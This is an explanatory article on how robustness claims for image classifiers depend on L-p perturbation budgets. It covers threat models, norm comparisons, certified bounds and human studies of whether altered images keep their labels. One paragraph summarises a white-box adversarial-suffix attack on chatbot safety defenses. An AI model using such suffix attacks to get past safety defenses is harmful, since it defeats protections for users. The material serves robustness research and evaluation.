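# Justifying L-p Bounds on Adversarial Perturbations, and the Perturbation Space Behind Worst-Case and Randomized Defenses

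## What a robustness claim assumes about the attacker

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model err. In the most studied case, the attacker takes a photograph that the model classifies correctly and changes its pixels so slightly that a person sees the same picture but the model gives it a different label. A defense is a method for preventing such errors. People who propose a defense usually claim that it makes the model robust, meaning that the model keeps giving the right answer under attack. That claim holds only for the input changes they allowed the attacker to make.

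In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a labelled photograph from the ImageNet dataset and gave it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier. For every pixel value, they computed whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's cost, the number that training tries to minimize. They then moved every value by .007 in the direction that raised the cost. This step is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image file after GoogLeNet converts the file to real numbers, so nobody can see the change, but it altered the classification.

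Goodfellow and colleagues start their explanation with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose there are n inputs, the weights have average size m, and each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The sum then moves by εmn. With 150,000 input values and an ε of .007, the sum moves by about 1,050 times the average weight, although no single pixel has changed noticeably. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for much the same thing to happen.

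### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

No defense could withstand an attacker without limits, who could replace the input image with a different one or flip bits in the network's weights. A robustness claim therefore needs a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as the stated assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities under which a defense is meant to hold. The paper treats the threat model as part of the defense. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, because nobody has said which failures would count against it.

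An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Sometimes only one kind of error matters. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless, but may not care if an attacker can get a harmless program flagged.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows the whole defense, to various kinds of black-box access, where the attacker may only be able to send queries and read the answers. Carlini and colleagues want evaluations to assume a white-box attacker. Their reason is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it is public except a small, replaceable key. Random numbers that a defense draws anew for each input can serve as such a key, provided the attacker knows the distribution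 they come from.

Capabilities are what the attacker can do, above all which inputs he can submit. A limit on his patience is usually a poor assumption. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner compare two defenses that are equally robust except that an adversarial example takes one second to produce against the first and ten seconds against the second, and they do not count the extra time as robustness.

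### The perturbation set and the size of a change

Mathematically, the capability assumption is a set. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) specifies, for each input x, the perturbations that the attacker may add to it. The resulting inputs, including x itself, form the perturbation set, or perturbation space, S(x). The changes need not be small. For a malware detector, S(x) could be all the programs that do the same damage as program x, however different their code looks.

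For images, though, researchers nearly always choose an L-p ball: all inputs whose difference from x has an L-p norm of at most ε. The norm is a way of measuring the size of the difference, and ε is the budget, the largest size the threat model allows. For a difference δ with components δ₁, δ₂ and so on, and for p of 1 or more, the definition is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

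As p grows, the largest component comes to dominate the sum, and the L-infinity norm is simply the size of that component. L0 is the number of components that differ from zero. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, since doubling a change leaves its L0 size the same, but the name has stuck.)

Take a picture of three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The attacker turns it into a uniform gray, with all three pixels at 0.5. The difference is (0.3, 0, −0.4), and its size depends on the norm:

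| Norm | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels that changed | 2 |
| L1 | 0.3 + 0 + 0.4 | 0.7 |
| L2 | square root of (0.09 + 0 + 0.16) | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 |

An L2 budget of 0.5 just permits this change, but an L-infinity budget of 0.3 does not, because the last pixel moves by more than 0.3. If the attacker instead moves every pixel by 0.3, to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, the change stays within the L-infinity budget, but its L2 size is about 0.52, which exceeds the L2 budget. Neither ball contains the other, so a claim about one does not establish the same claim about the other without further argument.

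If a defense is claimed to be robust to L2 changes of size up to 1.5, then, in the view of Carlini and colleagues, an attack has to stay within that L2 budget to refute the claim. An adversarial example with a small L-infinity norm that exceeds the L2 budget may well show that the defense is of little practical use, but the claim doesn't cover it.

In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini takes a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, and an L-infinity budget of 0.3, which he describes as the most common for that collection. A black pixel can become as bright as 0.3 and a white one as dark as 0.7. In one version of the image he brightens every pixel, in another he darkens every pixel, and in a third he brightens some and darkens others. All three lie inside the ball defined by this budget and still look like a 7. Which other images such a ball contains depends heavily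 on the norm and the number of pixels.

### Two measures of robustness

Once S(x) is fixed, robustness becomes a quantity that is at least in principle computable. Carlini and colleagues give the two definitions in common use. One is the expected worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

Here f is the model, y is the right answer for x, and the loss L measures how wrong the model's output is. For each input x, the formula takes the highest loss over all members of S(x), then averages these losses over the data. Mądry and colleagues train their networks by searching for parameters that make this average small. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the error rate under the worst allowed changes. One minus that rate is the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly whichever member of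 S(x) the attacker picks.

The other definition needs no budget. It is the average smallest distance to an error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x' :\, f(x') \neq y} D(x, x')\Big]$$

One way to measure a model's robustness is to take the distance from each input to the nearest point that the model gets wrong, then average these distances. Some researchers take the median instead. The distance can be, for instance, an L-p norm of the difference between the two points. For a targeted attack, only points to which the model gives the attacker's chosen label count.

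Two models can have the same average distance to the nearest error but different robust accuracy at a given perturbation budget. Suppose model A's nearest error is at distance 2 for every input, while model B's is at 0.5 for half the inputs and 3.5 for the other half. Both average 2. With a budget of 1, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B has 50%. With a budget of 3, A falls to zero and B stays at 50%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) ran 15 attacks against 16 models and found that which of two real defenses looks more robust can also depend on the budget. It therefore plots accuracy over a range of budgets. Such a curve doesn't depend on a single ε, but it still depends on the choice of norm.

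### What an attack can establish, and what a proof can

Computing the maximum in the first formula exactly is usually intractable, because S(x) contains too many points to try and the loss has no simple shape over them. Average performance is easier to estimate, by taking the mean over a few hundred random inputs. To estimate the worst case, researchers run attacks, which search S(x) for a point with high loss.

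A successful attack proves that the model errs on an allowed input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no such input exists. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on the robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it. Mądry and colleagues report that one of their networks, trained on CIFAR-10 images, keeps an accuracy of more than 64% against attackers without direct access to it and 46% against the strongest white-box attacks they tried. Running only the weaker attacks would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least 18 percentage points, since the 46% is also an upper bound.

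A certificate is a proof that no change inside a stated set alters the model's prediction on a given input. The share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because the model may also withstand every allowed change on inputs where the proof method fails. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, an attack finds errors for 40 of those 90, and certificates cover 35 of the other 50, then the robust accuracy is between 35% and 50%. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but they point out that a proof typically covers only a specific list of examples. It also doesn't cover changes outside the stated set.

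The gap between the upper and lower bounds can be wide, especially when a defense uses randomness. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) tested chatbot defenses with a white-box attack that adds a suffix to the user's query. The attack reduced the measured robustness of most deterministic defenses to nearly 0%. It gave only very loose upper bounds for the randomized defenses, but their true robustness is probably low because a suffix budget of 20 lets the attacker turn a harmful query into one that means something safe. The paper concludes that attacks alone are insufficient for evaluating such defenses and should be accompanied by certified lower bounds. However, if S(x) includes queries whose meaning has changed, a detector that changes its answer on those queries may be correct.

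### The two checklist items

Carlini and colleagues name three common reasons for studying robustness, and the reason affects what S(x) ought to contain.

One reason to study robustness is security, because somebody will attack the system, for instance to get spam past a filter. Another is to measure progress towards human-level abilities. Programs match or beat people at some tasks, yet small perturbations can reduce a model's accuracy to that of random guessing. Robustness therefore measures a difference between people and machines that ordinary accuracy misses.

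The remaining reason is worst-case testing, which does not require a real attacker. Many real environments are random in ways that are hard to predict, and random trials rarely turn up rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million independent trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing even one failure (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000). An imagined adversary who deliberately searches for the failure is much more likely to find it. If a powerful adversary cannot make the system misbehave, Carlini and colleagues take that as strong evidence that no unforeseen randomness will either. The strength of this inference depends on the set S(x) that the adversary searches, because he cannot find failures outside it.

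The second half of the paper is a checklist of flaws that its authors had seen in evaluations. Its opening group covers severe flaws, which in their judgment can invalidate a robustness claim completely. Under the instruction to state a precise threat model stand five points. The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, and it should state his goals, knowledge and capabilities. The other three points are these:

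- If security is the reason for a defense, its threat model should describe some attacker realistically.
- "For worst-case randomized defenses, the threat model captures the perturbation space."
- The authors of a defense should give a considered reason for any L-p bound they put on the attacker.

The last of these instructions is clear, but the checklist gives no procedure for following it. Elsewhere the paper calls the L-p threat model highly limited but defends research on it as a well-defined exercise. The point about "worst-case randomized defenses" is harder to interpret because the paper never explains the phrase.

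The point directly after the one about security-justified defenses may concern defenses that claim to withstand a random environment. The earlier point matches the security motive, so this one would naturally match the motive of worst-case testing, whose description uses both "worst-case" and "randomness". On this reading, S(x) must cover whatever the environment can produce, including rare conditions. For a car's vision system, the set would need to contain the actual variation in weather and camera position, which a small L-p ball may not.

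Or it may concern defenses that draw random numbers while classifying an input. "Randomized defenses" has this meaning further down the same checklist, where the authors advise evaluators to average over the randomness and to state in the threat model what the attacker knows about it. The threat model would then have to specify which inputs the attacker may submit and how the claim accounts for the defense's random draws, for example whether the attacker sees them and whether a single lucky draw counts as a success.

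The phrase's placement and the word "worst-case" support the reading about the environment, but its grammar supports the reading about the defense's own randomness, because it describes the defense as randomized. The paper is intended as a living document and its source text is in a public repository, so a later revision could have resolved the question. The repository text is longer than the version of 18 February 2019. It adds advice on running attacks to convergence and restarting them from several random points, and a passage on limits to an attacker's computing power. Both checklist items are unchanged, however, and no explanation has been added. The ambiguity therefore remains, and later sections examine both readings.

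## What an L-p ball contains and leaves out

An L-p bound consists of a norm and a size limit, and each needs its own justification. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, researchers often allow changes of up to 8/255 in the L-infinity norm or 0.5 in the L2 norm. These two balls contain very different images.

### Converting between norms

For a difference δ with d components, each norm limits the other:

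$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The squared L2 norm of a perturbation with d components is the sum of the squared components. That sum is at least as large as its largest term, which is the square of the L-infinity norm, and at most d times as large. Taking square roots shows that the L2 norm is at least the L-infinity norm and at most √d times it. The two norms are equal when only one component changes, and the L2 norm is √d times the L-infinity norm when all components change by the same magnitude.

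A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, so d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 reaches a corner of the L-infinity ball. That change has an L2 norm of about 1.74, roughly three and a half times the L2 budget of 0.5. Even a point drawn at random from this L-infinity ball has an L2 norm of about 1.0, so nearly all of the ball's volume lies outside the L2 ball. The largest L-infinity ball that fits inside the L2 ball has a radius of 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255.

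The L2 ball still contains some changes that the L-infinity ball leaves out. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can move a single color value from 0.2 to 0.7. The L-infinity size of this change is 0.5, almost sixteen times 8/255. With the same L2 budget, the attacker could instead move at most 254 of the 3,072 values by 8/255 each.

Croce and Hein (2019) show in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p \geq 1$* that neither ball contains the other if the L2 budget is larger than the L-infinity budget but smaller than √d times that budget. For an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this means any L2 budget between 0.031 and 1.74, so a proof of robustness for the L-infinity ball also proves robustness for L2 budgets up to 0.031, but not for larger ones.

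An MNIST image has 28 by 28 gray pixels, so √d is 28, and a corner of the L-infinity ball of radius 0.3 has an L2 norm of 8.4. Carlini and colleagues put the median L2 distance between a digit and the most similar image with a different label below 9. An L2 ball big enough to hold the whole L-infinity ball would therefore come close to including a different digit for half of the images. The L-infinity ball normally doesn't include one. To turn a 7 into a 1, for example, the attacker has to erase ink, which means moving some pixels across most of the range between white and black, but the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3.

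Changes with the same L2 norm can look very different. On MNIST, a change with an L2 norm of 4.5 can turn 20 pixels from black to white or shift every pixel by 0.16.

### Why no model can withstand an L-infinity budget of 0.5

As the L-infinity budget grows, the attacker can remove more of an image's contrast. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so with a budget of 0.3, pixels that were black and white still differ by at least 0.4. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform gray, because no pixel is more than 0.5 away from the middle value.

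The model then receives the same gray square whatever the right answer was. The best it can do is name the most common class, which gives 10% accuracy with ten equally common classes. Randomness in the defense doesn't help, because random answers are also right 10% of the time on average. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model.

Mądry and colleagues used this argument in 2017 against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. Carlini and colleagues then made it one of their sanity tests for evaluations. Published evaluations still fail this test. In May 2024, Carlini pointed to a defense paper at IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, that claimed more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5. He changed one line of its evaluation code, and the accuracy fell to 0%. A paper at the previous year's conference reported that attacks succeeded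 only about 30% of the time at a budget of 2.5, although a budget of 1.0 lets the attacker swap any image for any other.

Low-contrast images lose their content at smaller budgets. If all the values in a photograph lie between 0.3 and 0.7, a budget of 0.2 is enough to turn it solid gray. This may partly explain why, as Carlini and colleagues note, noise of L-infinity size 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable, while people can often still read MNIST digits at 0.3.

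A similar limit exists for L2 budgets, and it applies well before the attacker can reach uniform gray, which on MNIST can take an L2 change of up to 14. If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, an attacker with a budget of D/2 can turn either one into the image halfway between them, and the model has to be wrong about at least one of them. The median distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest one with a different label is below 9, so a budget of 4.5 is enough to do this for at least half of the digits. Many digits may share the same neighbor, so this doesn't imply that accuracy can be at most 50% or 75%.

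Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network at exactly this L2 size and reported quite good accuracy, though this is again only an upper bound. They add that changes this large could confuse even a person.

### Ordinary changes outside the ball

Some changes that people hardly notice have very large L-p norms. For example, a white vertical stroke on a black background, 20 pixels high and two wide, looks roughly like a handwritten 1. Shifting it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black on its left edge and 20 white on its right. This change has an L2 norm of √40, or about 6.3, and an L-infinity norm of 1, so no L-infinity budget below 1 permits it.

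Shifting the stroke by two pixels changes 80 pixels and gives an L2 norm of about 8.9. Shifting it by ten pixels gives the same norm, because the L2 norm compares the images pixel by pixel and doesn't measure how far the ink has moved. Rotating the stroke by six degrees around its middle moves its ends by about one pixel, which also changes some pixels there almost completely.

A change in brightness affects every value in an image. If every value of a CIFAR-10 image is at most 0.9, adding 0.1 to all of them produces a change with an L-infinity norm of 0.1, more than three times the usual budget. The L2 norm of the change is about 5.5, eleven times the usual L2 budget.

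These omissions matter when researchers claim that a defense improves robustness in general. Carlini and colleagues recommend also testing such defenses with random rotations and shifts, common image corruptions and Gaussian noise, and they warn against training on these tests.

### Measured overlap between attacks

Any two of these balls share many points, since both contain all sufficiently small changes. Croce and Hein counted how many of the adversarial examples found in one norm's ball also lay in another's. They attacked ordinarily trained networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The attack was projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps that raise the loss and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it.

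The L1, L2 and L-infinity budgets were, in that order, 1, 0.3 and 0.1 on the first two datasets; 3, 0.2 and 4/255 on the traffic-sign dataset; and 2, 0.1 and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Changes found by | Share inside | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 attack | L-infinity ball | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L-infinity attack | L1 ball | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L1 attack | L2 ball | 4.5% | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
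| L2 attack | L1 ball | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L2 attack | L-infinity ball | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 16% |
| L-infinity attack | L2 ball | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The L1 and L-infinity attacks never produced a perturbation that satisfied both norm bounds. Yet most of the L1 ball's volume lies inside the L-infinity ball, so volume is a poor measure of what an attacker can do.

The zeros are partly due to how the attacks work. An L-infinity bound limits how far each pixel can move but not how many pixels can move, so an attacker tends to move most of them to the limit. On MNIST this gives an L2 norm of up to 2.8, far above the L2 bound of 0.3. The measurements therefore show that the attacks find different changes, but a change inside both balls might still fool the model.

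The 100% figure on MNIST probably has a similar explanation. An L2 change of size 0.3 fits into the L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 if the attacker spreads it evenly over nine pixels. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the attacker would have to spread an L2 change of the maximum allowed size over at least 163 color values to make it fit.

Croce and Hein also tested networks from their own earlier work, each trained to withstand attacks in a single norm. For one traffic sign network, they could prove that no L-infinity attack within 4/255 would raise its error above 36.6%. Under L1 attacks with a budget of 3, its error was at least 87.8%, compared with 60.5% for the ordinary network. Training for L-infinity robustness had apparently made the network easier to fool with L1 attacks.

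Suppose now that a model withstands every change in the L1 ball and every change in the L-infinity ball. One might expect this to cover most L2 changes too, since L2 lies between the other two norms. Croce and Hein calculate the smallest L2 norm that a change outside both balls can have:

$$\sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}$$

The attacker escapes both balls with the smallest L2 change by pushing one component just past the L-infinity budget and spreading the rest of the required L1 size evenly over all the others. With the CIFAR-10 budgets above, that change is only about 0.037, so the two guarantees together don't cover the L2 budget of 0.1. If the network is linear in the region around the image, the guarantee extends to points between the two balls and reaches an L2 distance of about 0.125. Croce and Hein use this to train networks against several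 norms at once.

### Where 0.3, 8/255 and 0.5 came from

Goodfellow and colleagues gave two reasons for an L-infinity bound in 2014. The first is that an 8-bit image file discards differences finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white, so a classifier should not react to them. This precision limit applies to each pixel value separately, so it supports using the L-infinity norm, but only with a budget below 1/255, not 8/255.

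Their second reason concerns MNIST, where they used a budget of 0.25. Each pixel there essentially means "ink" or "no ink", so they thought it fair to expect a classifier to handle changes within a range of width 0.5, and they noted that people can easily read the altered digits. The same reasoning would support 0.3 or 0.45, because on a purely black and white image, rounding each pixel to the nearer color undoes any change smaller than 0.5. On CIFAR-10, preprocessed so that the values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, they used 0.1 without giving a reason.

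*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the step size in Goodfellow's attack as small enough to be undetectable. That fits the ImageNet example but hardly fits a change of 0.25 on MNIST. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found that networks trained at one fixed perturbation budget became robust only to changes of that size. It recommends drawing a new budget at random for each training image, and got its best results with values between 0 and 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

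In their 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues used L-infinity bounds of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 without giving a reason for either number. They wanted the perturbation set to capture which images look alike, called the L-infinity ball a "natural notion" and left more comprehensive measures of similarity to future research.

Later experiments suggest why 0.3 may have lasted. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) retrained the MNIST network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, and training failed at every budget above 0.3. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that ordinary adversarial training, which trains a network on the adversarial examples an attack finds, breaks down at about 0.35, and proposes different starting weights as a remedy. So 0.3 is close to the largest budget the standard method could handle.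 That makes it convenient for researchers but gives no reason to expect an attacker to stay within it.

Researchers took longer to settle on perturbation budgets for CIFAR-10. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used 4/255 for L-infinity and 0.314 for L2. In the 2019 benchmark by Dong and colleagues, two of the CIFAR-10 defenses were designed for 8/255, but a certified defense was designed for 2/255. Croce and Hein also took their L2 and L-infinity budgets from earlier papers.

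In June 2019, *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* called an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 a "relatively standard benchmark". For larger images, it scaled the budget roughly in proportion to √d, where d is the input dimension, which keeps the typical change per pixel about the same. A 224 by 224 image has sides seven times as long as a CIFAR-10 image, so its budget is seven times as large, or 3.5, the value the paper used for one version of ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 model trained at 1.0 instead of 0.5 gave almost the same results, and the paper leaves a more direct way of choosing the budget to future work.

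After that, papers could simply adopt the numbers. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) lists 0.032, which is about 8/255, and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 in a table of training settings that includes no reason for either value. In 2024 Carlini still described the strongest defense papers as claiming something like 95% accuracy on MNIST at 0.3. Shared budgets make results comparable, but citing earlier papers that gave no reason doesn't provide the justification the checklist calls for.

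*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) at least states a procedure for choosing a range of budgets for each type of attack. The range starts at the largest budget at which an adversarially trained model does about as well under attack as an ordinary model does without one. For a 100-class version of ImageNet, this means accuracy within 3 points of 87%. The range ends at the smallest budget that either reduces an adversarially trained model's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. Better adversarial training would change the budgets set by the accuracy criteria. Only the test of whether people are confused concerns the images themselves.

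## Justifying the bound by whether the correct answer changes

People most often justify an L-p bound by arguing that a small change doesn't alter what an image shows. If an attacked photograph of a horse still shows a horse, the model's answer shouldn't change either. According to *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* by Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), small L-p balls were originally meant to contain only changes that people would not notice. That is a stricter requirement, because many visible changes, such as a scratch across the photograph, also leave the correct label the same.

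This argument requires the perturbation set S(x) to meet two conditions. The first is validity, which means that every input in S(x) must have the same correct answer as x. If x is a picture of a horse and S(x) includes a picture of a dog, a model that is robust on S(x) must label the dog a horse. The second is coverage, which means that S(x) should contain the label-preserving changes that matter for the robustness claim. If S(x) leaves out slight rotations, a model can be robust on S(x) and still fail when the camera is tilted.

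Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, express the same distinction in terms of sufficient and necessary conditions. A small L-p distance is sufficient for similarity if all images within that distance look alike, and necessary if all images that look alike are within it. They argue that it is neither for the norms and thresholds in common use.

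### Label-preserving changes outside the ball

L-p balls fail the coverage requirement. Sharif and colleagues show a small photograph of a dog and a slightly rotated and shifted copy that a neural network classifies as a cat. In this pair and a similar one, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 color values differ, the L2 distance is at least 15.83 and the L-infinity distance is at least 0.87. Enlarging the ball cannot fix this, because an L-infinity bound of 0.5 already lets the attacker turn every image gray.

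Robustness inside the ball doesn't carry over to such changes either. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255. It classified 49.0% of the test images correctly under such attacks, but only 4.8% under an attack that slightly displaces the pixels. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, found that networks trained against added noise remained vulnerable to geometric changes, and vice versa.

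### Images inside the ball that people read differently

To test validity, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. They ran one study each for L0, L2 and L-infinity. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images.

In every study, one group saw unaltered images, a second saw images that an attack had altered to fool a neural network, and a third saw images about as close to the originals but meant to mislead people as well as the network. For L0, a team member made the third group's images by editing 75 MNIST digits by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels on average. For the other two norms, the researchers altered 100 CIFAR-10 images with an attack that also lowered their SSIM, a score of how similar two images look.

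| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Participants | Correct on unaltered images | Correct on images meant to fool the network | Correct on images meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4.5 to 4.9% of pixels | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the clearest. Participants who saw the hand-edited digits were almost always "wrong" by the original label and rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5, so they evidently saw a different digit. In the two CIFAR-10 studies, confidence fell to about 3. Participants had to pick one of the ten labels, so many may have been guessing at images that no longer clearly showed anything.

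The CIFAR-10 budgets were also large. The L2 budget of 6 is twelve times the now customary 0.5, and the L-infinity budget of 0.1 is about three times the customary 8/255. Sharif and colleagues found no accepted upper limit for L2, so they chose 6 themselves, and they acknowledge that lower thresholds might make it impossible to fool people. Their study therefore shows that an L-p ball can fail the validity requirement, but it doesn't show that the smaller balls now customary for CIFAR-10 fail it.

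Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested MNIST budgets of 0.3, the customary value, and 0.4. They looked for invariance adversarial examples, which are altered images whose correct label has changed although the model's answer has not. Their program took a test digit and searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then used that image as a template for altering the original within the budget. They ran the program on 100 digits for each budget, and one of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

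Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

| L-infinity budget | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The ball of radius 0.3 around a digit normally contains no other digit from the dataset. But people can apparently read a digit from faint strokes, so perturbations within that radius changed their answer for at least a fifth of the digits.

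Tramèr and colleagues gave the images that people had relabeled to several models. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network matched the human labels on 33% of the images, and the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for this budget matched them on none. They also tested a network proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under every change of up to 0.4. On all 100 images that the program had altered at this budget, the network gave the original label for 96% but matched the human labels for only 63%. On the hand-altered images, it matched the human labels for 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, which people no longer give to many of these images.

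A budget of 0.4 may be fine if the task is to identify the digit that was there before the attack, but not if the task is to read images as people do. One could object that the original label is still correct and that people misread the perturbed image, since rounding every pixel to black or white recovers the original digit almost perfectly at these budgets. But label preservation is defined by what the image shows, so the correct label here is the one people would give it.

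### Why a model that is constant over too large a ball must err

Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest change that gives an input x with label y a different correct label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : x+\delta \text{ correctly belongs to a class other than } y\}$$

Suppose that x shows a 3 and that the closest image showing some other digit is x₂, which shows a 5. The rest follows in four steps:

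1. If ε is at least ε*(x), then x₂ lies inside the ball around x.
2. A model that is constant over this ball gives x and x₂ the same answer.
3. The correct answers for x and x₂ differ, so the model is wrong about at least one of them.
4. If it is right about x, it must call the 5 a 3.

Better training can't help, because the argument depends only on the model's answer staying the same. Choosing an ε below ε*(x) restores validity for this input, but the smaller ball usually leaves out other images of a 3 that lie further from x than x₂ does, such as the same 3 shifted by a few pixels. The model may get those images wrong. For such an input, no single ε gives both validity and full coverage.

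Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 norm of 19, and random noise of the same norm is imperceptible. With a budget of 19 or more, a robust model must still label the pineapple image a goldfinch, while a smaller budget excludes that noise.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST consists of centered, upright digits and contains few images like x₂. This also explains how a model can learn to be too robust. The number of bright pixels has little to do with what makes a digit an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, and noise of size 0.4 doesn't destroy that clue.

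Smaller training budgets reduced the effect, but even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often on the relabeled images than an undefended network did. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits improved agreement, but when the training budget was large, agreement stayed below the undefended network's level.

### What people see at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the customary bound for CIFAR-10. They trained a network with a then-record accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the research team labeled the altered versions of these images, rated their confidence as high or low, and then labeled the unaltered versions. GPT-4,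 an OpenAI language model that accepts images, also labeled the altered versions.

The three people were on average 25% less accurate on the altered images than on the unaltered ones. Bartoldson and colleagues assume that people would have labeled the other 7,371 altered images correctly. On that assumption, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, so the three people labeled roughly 64% of the 2,629 images correctly, compared with about 44% for GPT-4.

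Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters, or one rater with high confidence, gave it the original label. 727 images failed this test. In 39% of them, most raters made the same mistake as the network, and the researchers report that these images clearly depict an object of the wrong class. The others show no clear object. Removing all 727 images from the benchmark raised the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%.

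They also fitted curves to hundreds of training runs, and these predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing power goes into training. The paper's evidence supports the claim that a model that answers as people do will probably score about 90% on this benchmark, which is narrower than the abstract's conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible. A model that keeps the original label could in principle score higher, as the certified MNIST network did at a bound of 0.4. But part of any gain beyond the human level would come from giving images a label that no longer fits them.

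The 90% is a rough estimate. It comes from three raters on the research team, who also mislabeled more than a tenth of the unaltered images, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. But AutoAttack targeted the network. An attack designed to mislead people would probably find more label changes inside the same balls, so people's worst-case accuracy may well be below 90%.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar observation for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Attacks within 8/255 that fooled the model it examines "not infrequently" changed what people saw. This observation is informal, without a controlled human study, but it agrees with the CIFAR-10 result.

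### Noticing a change is a different test

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 asked people whether they could spot an alteration, which doesn't tell us whether the label has changed. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared pairs of face photographs side by side and said which one was altered, or that both were the same. At a budget of 4/255 they found the altered photograph 35% of the time, about what guessing among the three answers would give. At 16/255 they found it 88.3% of the time. Invisibility may therefore justify a budget of 4/255 for these photographs, but not 16/255, even if everybody can still recognize the person.

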